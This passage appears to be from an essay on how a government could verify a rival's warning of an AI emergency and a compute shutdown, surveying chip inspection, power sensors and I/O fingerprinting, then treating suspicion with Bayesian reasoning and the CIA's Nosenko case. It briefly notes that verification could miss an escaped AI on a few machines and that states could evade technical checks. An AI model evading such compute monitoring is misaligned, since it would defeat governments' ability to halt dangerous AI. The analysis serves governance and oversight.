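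Inspection is the most practical method today, but it also reveals the most information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as currently deployable but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that inspectors or approved devices continually check that powered-off chips stay off. It would allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, which suits a receiver that fears spies.

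Power sensors look promising for verifying a suspension. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the electric current that an Nvidia H200 drew while it ran training, everyday use of a model and work unrelated to AI. Some of the training was disguised as everyday use. Scher and Thiergart expect that it would be difficult to tell from a chip's power use what the chip is doing if a government is trying to hide it. It should be much easier to tell whether the chip is on, and an on-or-off reading would reveal nothing about B's models. But somebody would have to install the sensors beforehand and protect them from tampering, and the sensors couldn't detect chips that B had never declared.

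*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that records a digital fingerprint and timestamp for all data entering or leaving a data center. B could later show A that the work it declared matches the fingerprints. A would not have to trust B's chips, though both sides would have to accept the device. This could help A learn after the emergency whether a site had been quiet, but it wouldn't reassure A during the 72 hours unless B answered A's questions immediately.

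Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check AI agreements, using chips, attached devices and people. They conclude that methods involving people, such as whistleblower programs, could be ready soonest. They also conclude that a determined state could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. They designed all these methods for projects that use thousands of chips for months, so even a finished system might miss an escaped AI running on a few machines.

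Checking a shutdown is at least less intrusive than checking limits on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods for checking research limits, including search warrants and reviews of developers' training code. A government that let a rival read its training code would give away much of what it wanted to protect.

Coe and Vaynman suggest using a third party that sees everything but reports only whether a state has complied. This works only if the monitored state trusts the third party to keep its secrets, and B would have reason to doubt that after the American spying in Iraq. Better remote sensing would also help, because A would then need less access, though B might worry that A can watch its data centers from afar.

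Most methods that could be ready in an emergency expose B, so the two governments would have to prepare better ones in advance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI when governments decide to. It lists emergency response among the questions that still need research.

Rivals that expect deception sometimes agree to close monitoring. Vaynman's 2026 book on arms control finds that they may take this calculated risk when domestic political events, such as a change of leader, make the future uncertain. B's suspicion therefore doesn't rule out an agreement on how to verify a shutdown, and might be a reason to want one.

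### A test for paranoia

It is normal to consider whether a rival's message is a trick, and B would be careless not to. *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, a chapter from a CIA book on how analysts think, advises analysts to list every plausible explanation before judging any of them, and notes that deception is often one of them.

Paranoia is easier to identify from what a government does than from how afraid it is. B is paranoid about A's warnings if it holds *f* above what the record supports, or if no evidence could persuade it to lower *f*. By this definition, whether an official is paranoid depends on whether he changes his estimate when the evidence changes, however frightened or calm he is.

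The record allows a fairly wide range of estimates of how often a rival would send a false warning. States have used inspections and vaccinations as cover, and rivals have sent each other true warnings, but no government is publicly known to have sent a suspension request, true or false. B can reasonably choose a pessimistic estimate if it can name the cases behind it. In the illustration, though, B refuses only if it thinks A would send a false warning on more than 38 of every 100 occasions when there is no emergency. Stuxnet shows that a state can deceive a rival's engineers, but not that it would do so this often.

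B also has to measure *f* and *p* over the same period. If A fakes an emergency once in 2,000 weeks, *f* is 0.0005 per week. B's belief after a warning is then 0.64 if real emergencies happen once in 1,000 weeks, but less than 0.02 if they happen once in 100,000 weeks. An official who calls A honest because it rarely lies, or dishonest because it once did, is ignoring how rare real emergencies are.

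Officials who would count any search result as evidence of a trick are also making a mathematical mistake. How likely they think a trick is before the search should be the average of how likely they would think it after each possible result, weighted by the chance of that result. If finding the file would make them think a trick more likely, finding nothing has to make them think it less likely.

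The CIA made a mistake of this kind with Yuriy Nosenko, a Soviet intelligence officer who offered it his services in 1962 and defected in 1964. An earlier defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had warned that Moscow would send false defectors after him, and James Angleton, the head of CIA counterintelligence, trusted Golitsyn. Nosenko supplied valuable secrets, but officials who suspected him could explain them as a sacrifice Moscow had made to make him seem genuine. The CIA kept him in isolation for more than three years before it accepted that he was probably telling the truth.

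Heuer, in *Nosenko*, later examined the arguments for and against Nosenko being genuine. According to CIA's *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, he had spent 24 years as an operations officer and had taught about deception. One argument for Nosenko was that his information had harmed Moscow too much to be bait. Heuer thought this kind of reasoning could help show that a source was genuine but could not show that he was false, since honest sources also provide information that does an adversary little harm. Likewise, if A makes a sacrifice to back up its warning, B should count that in A's favor, but B should not treat the lack of a sacrifice as proof that A is lying.

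According to an introduction to Heuer's study, after Nosenko was cleared, his case helped discredit Angleton's way of thinking, which eventually contributed to years of reluctance to suspect Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who was spying for Moscow. B could make the same mistake if one true warning from A led it to stop checking the next. Its estimate of *f* could then only go down, and would be no better supported than an estimate that could only go up.
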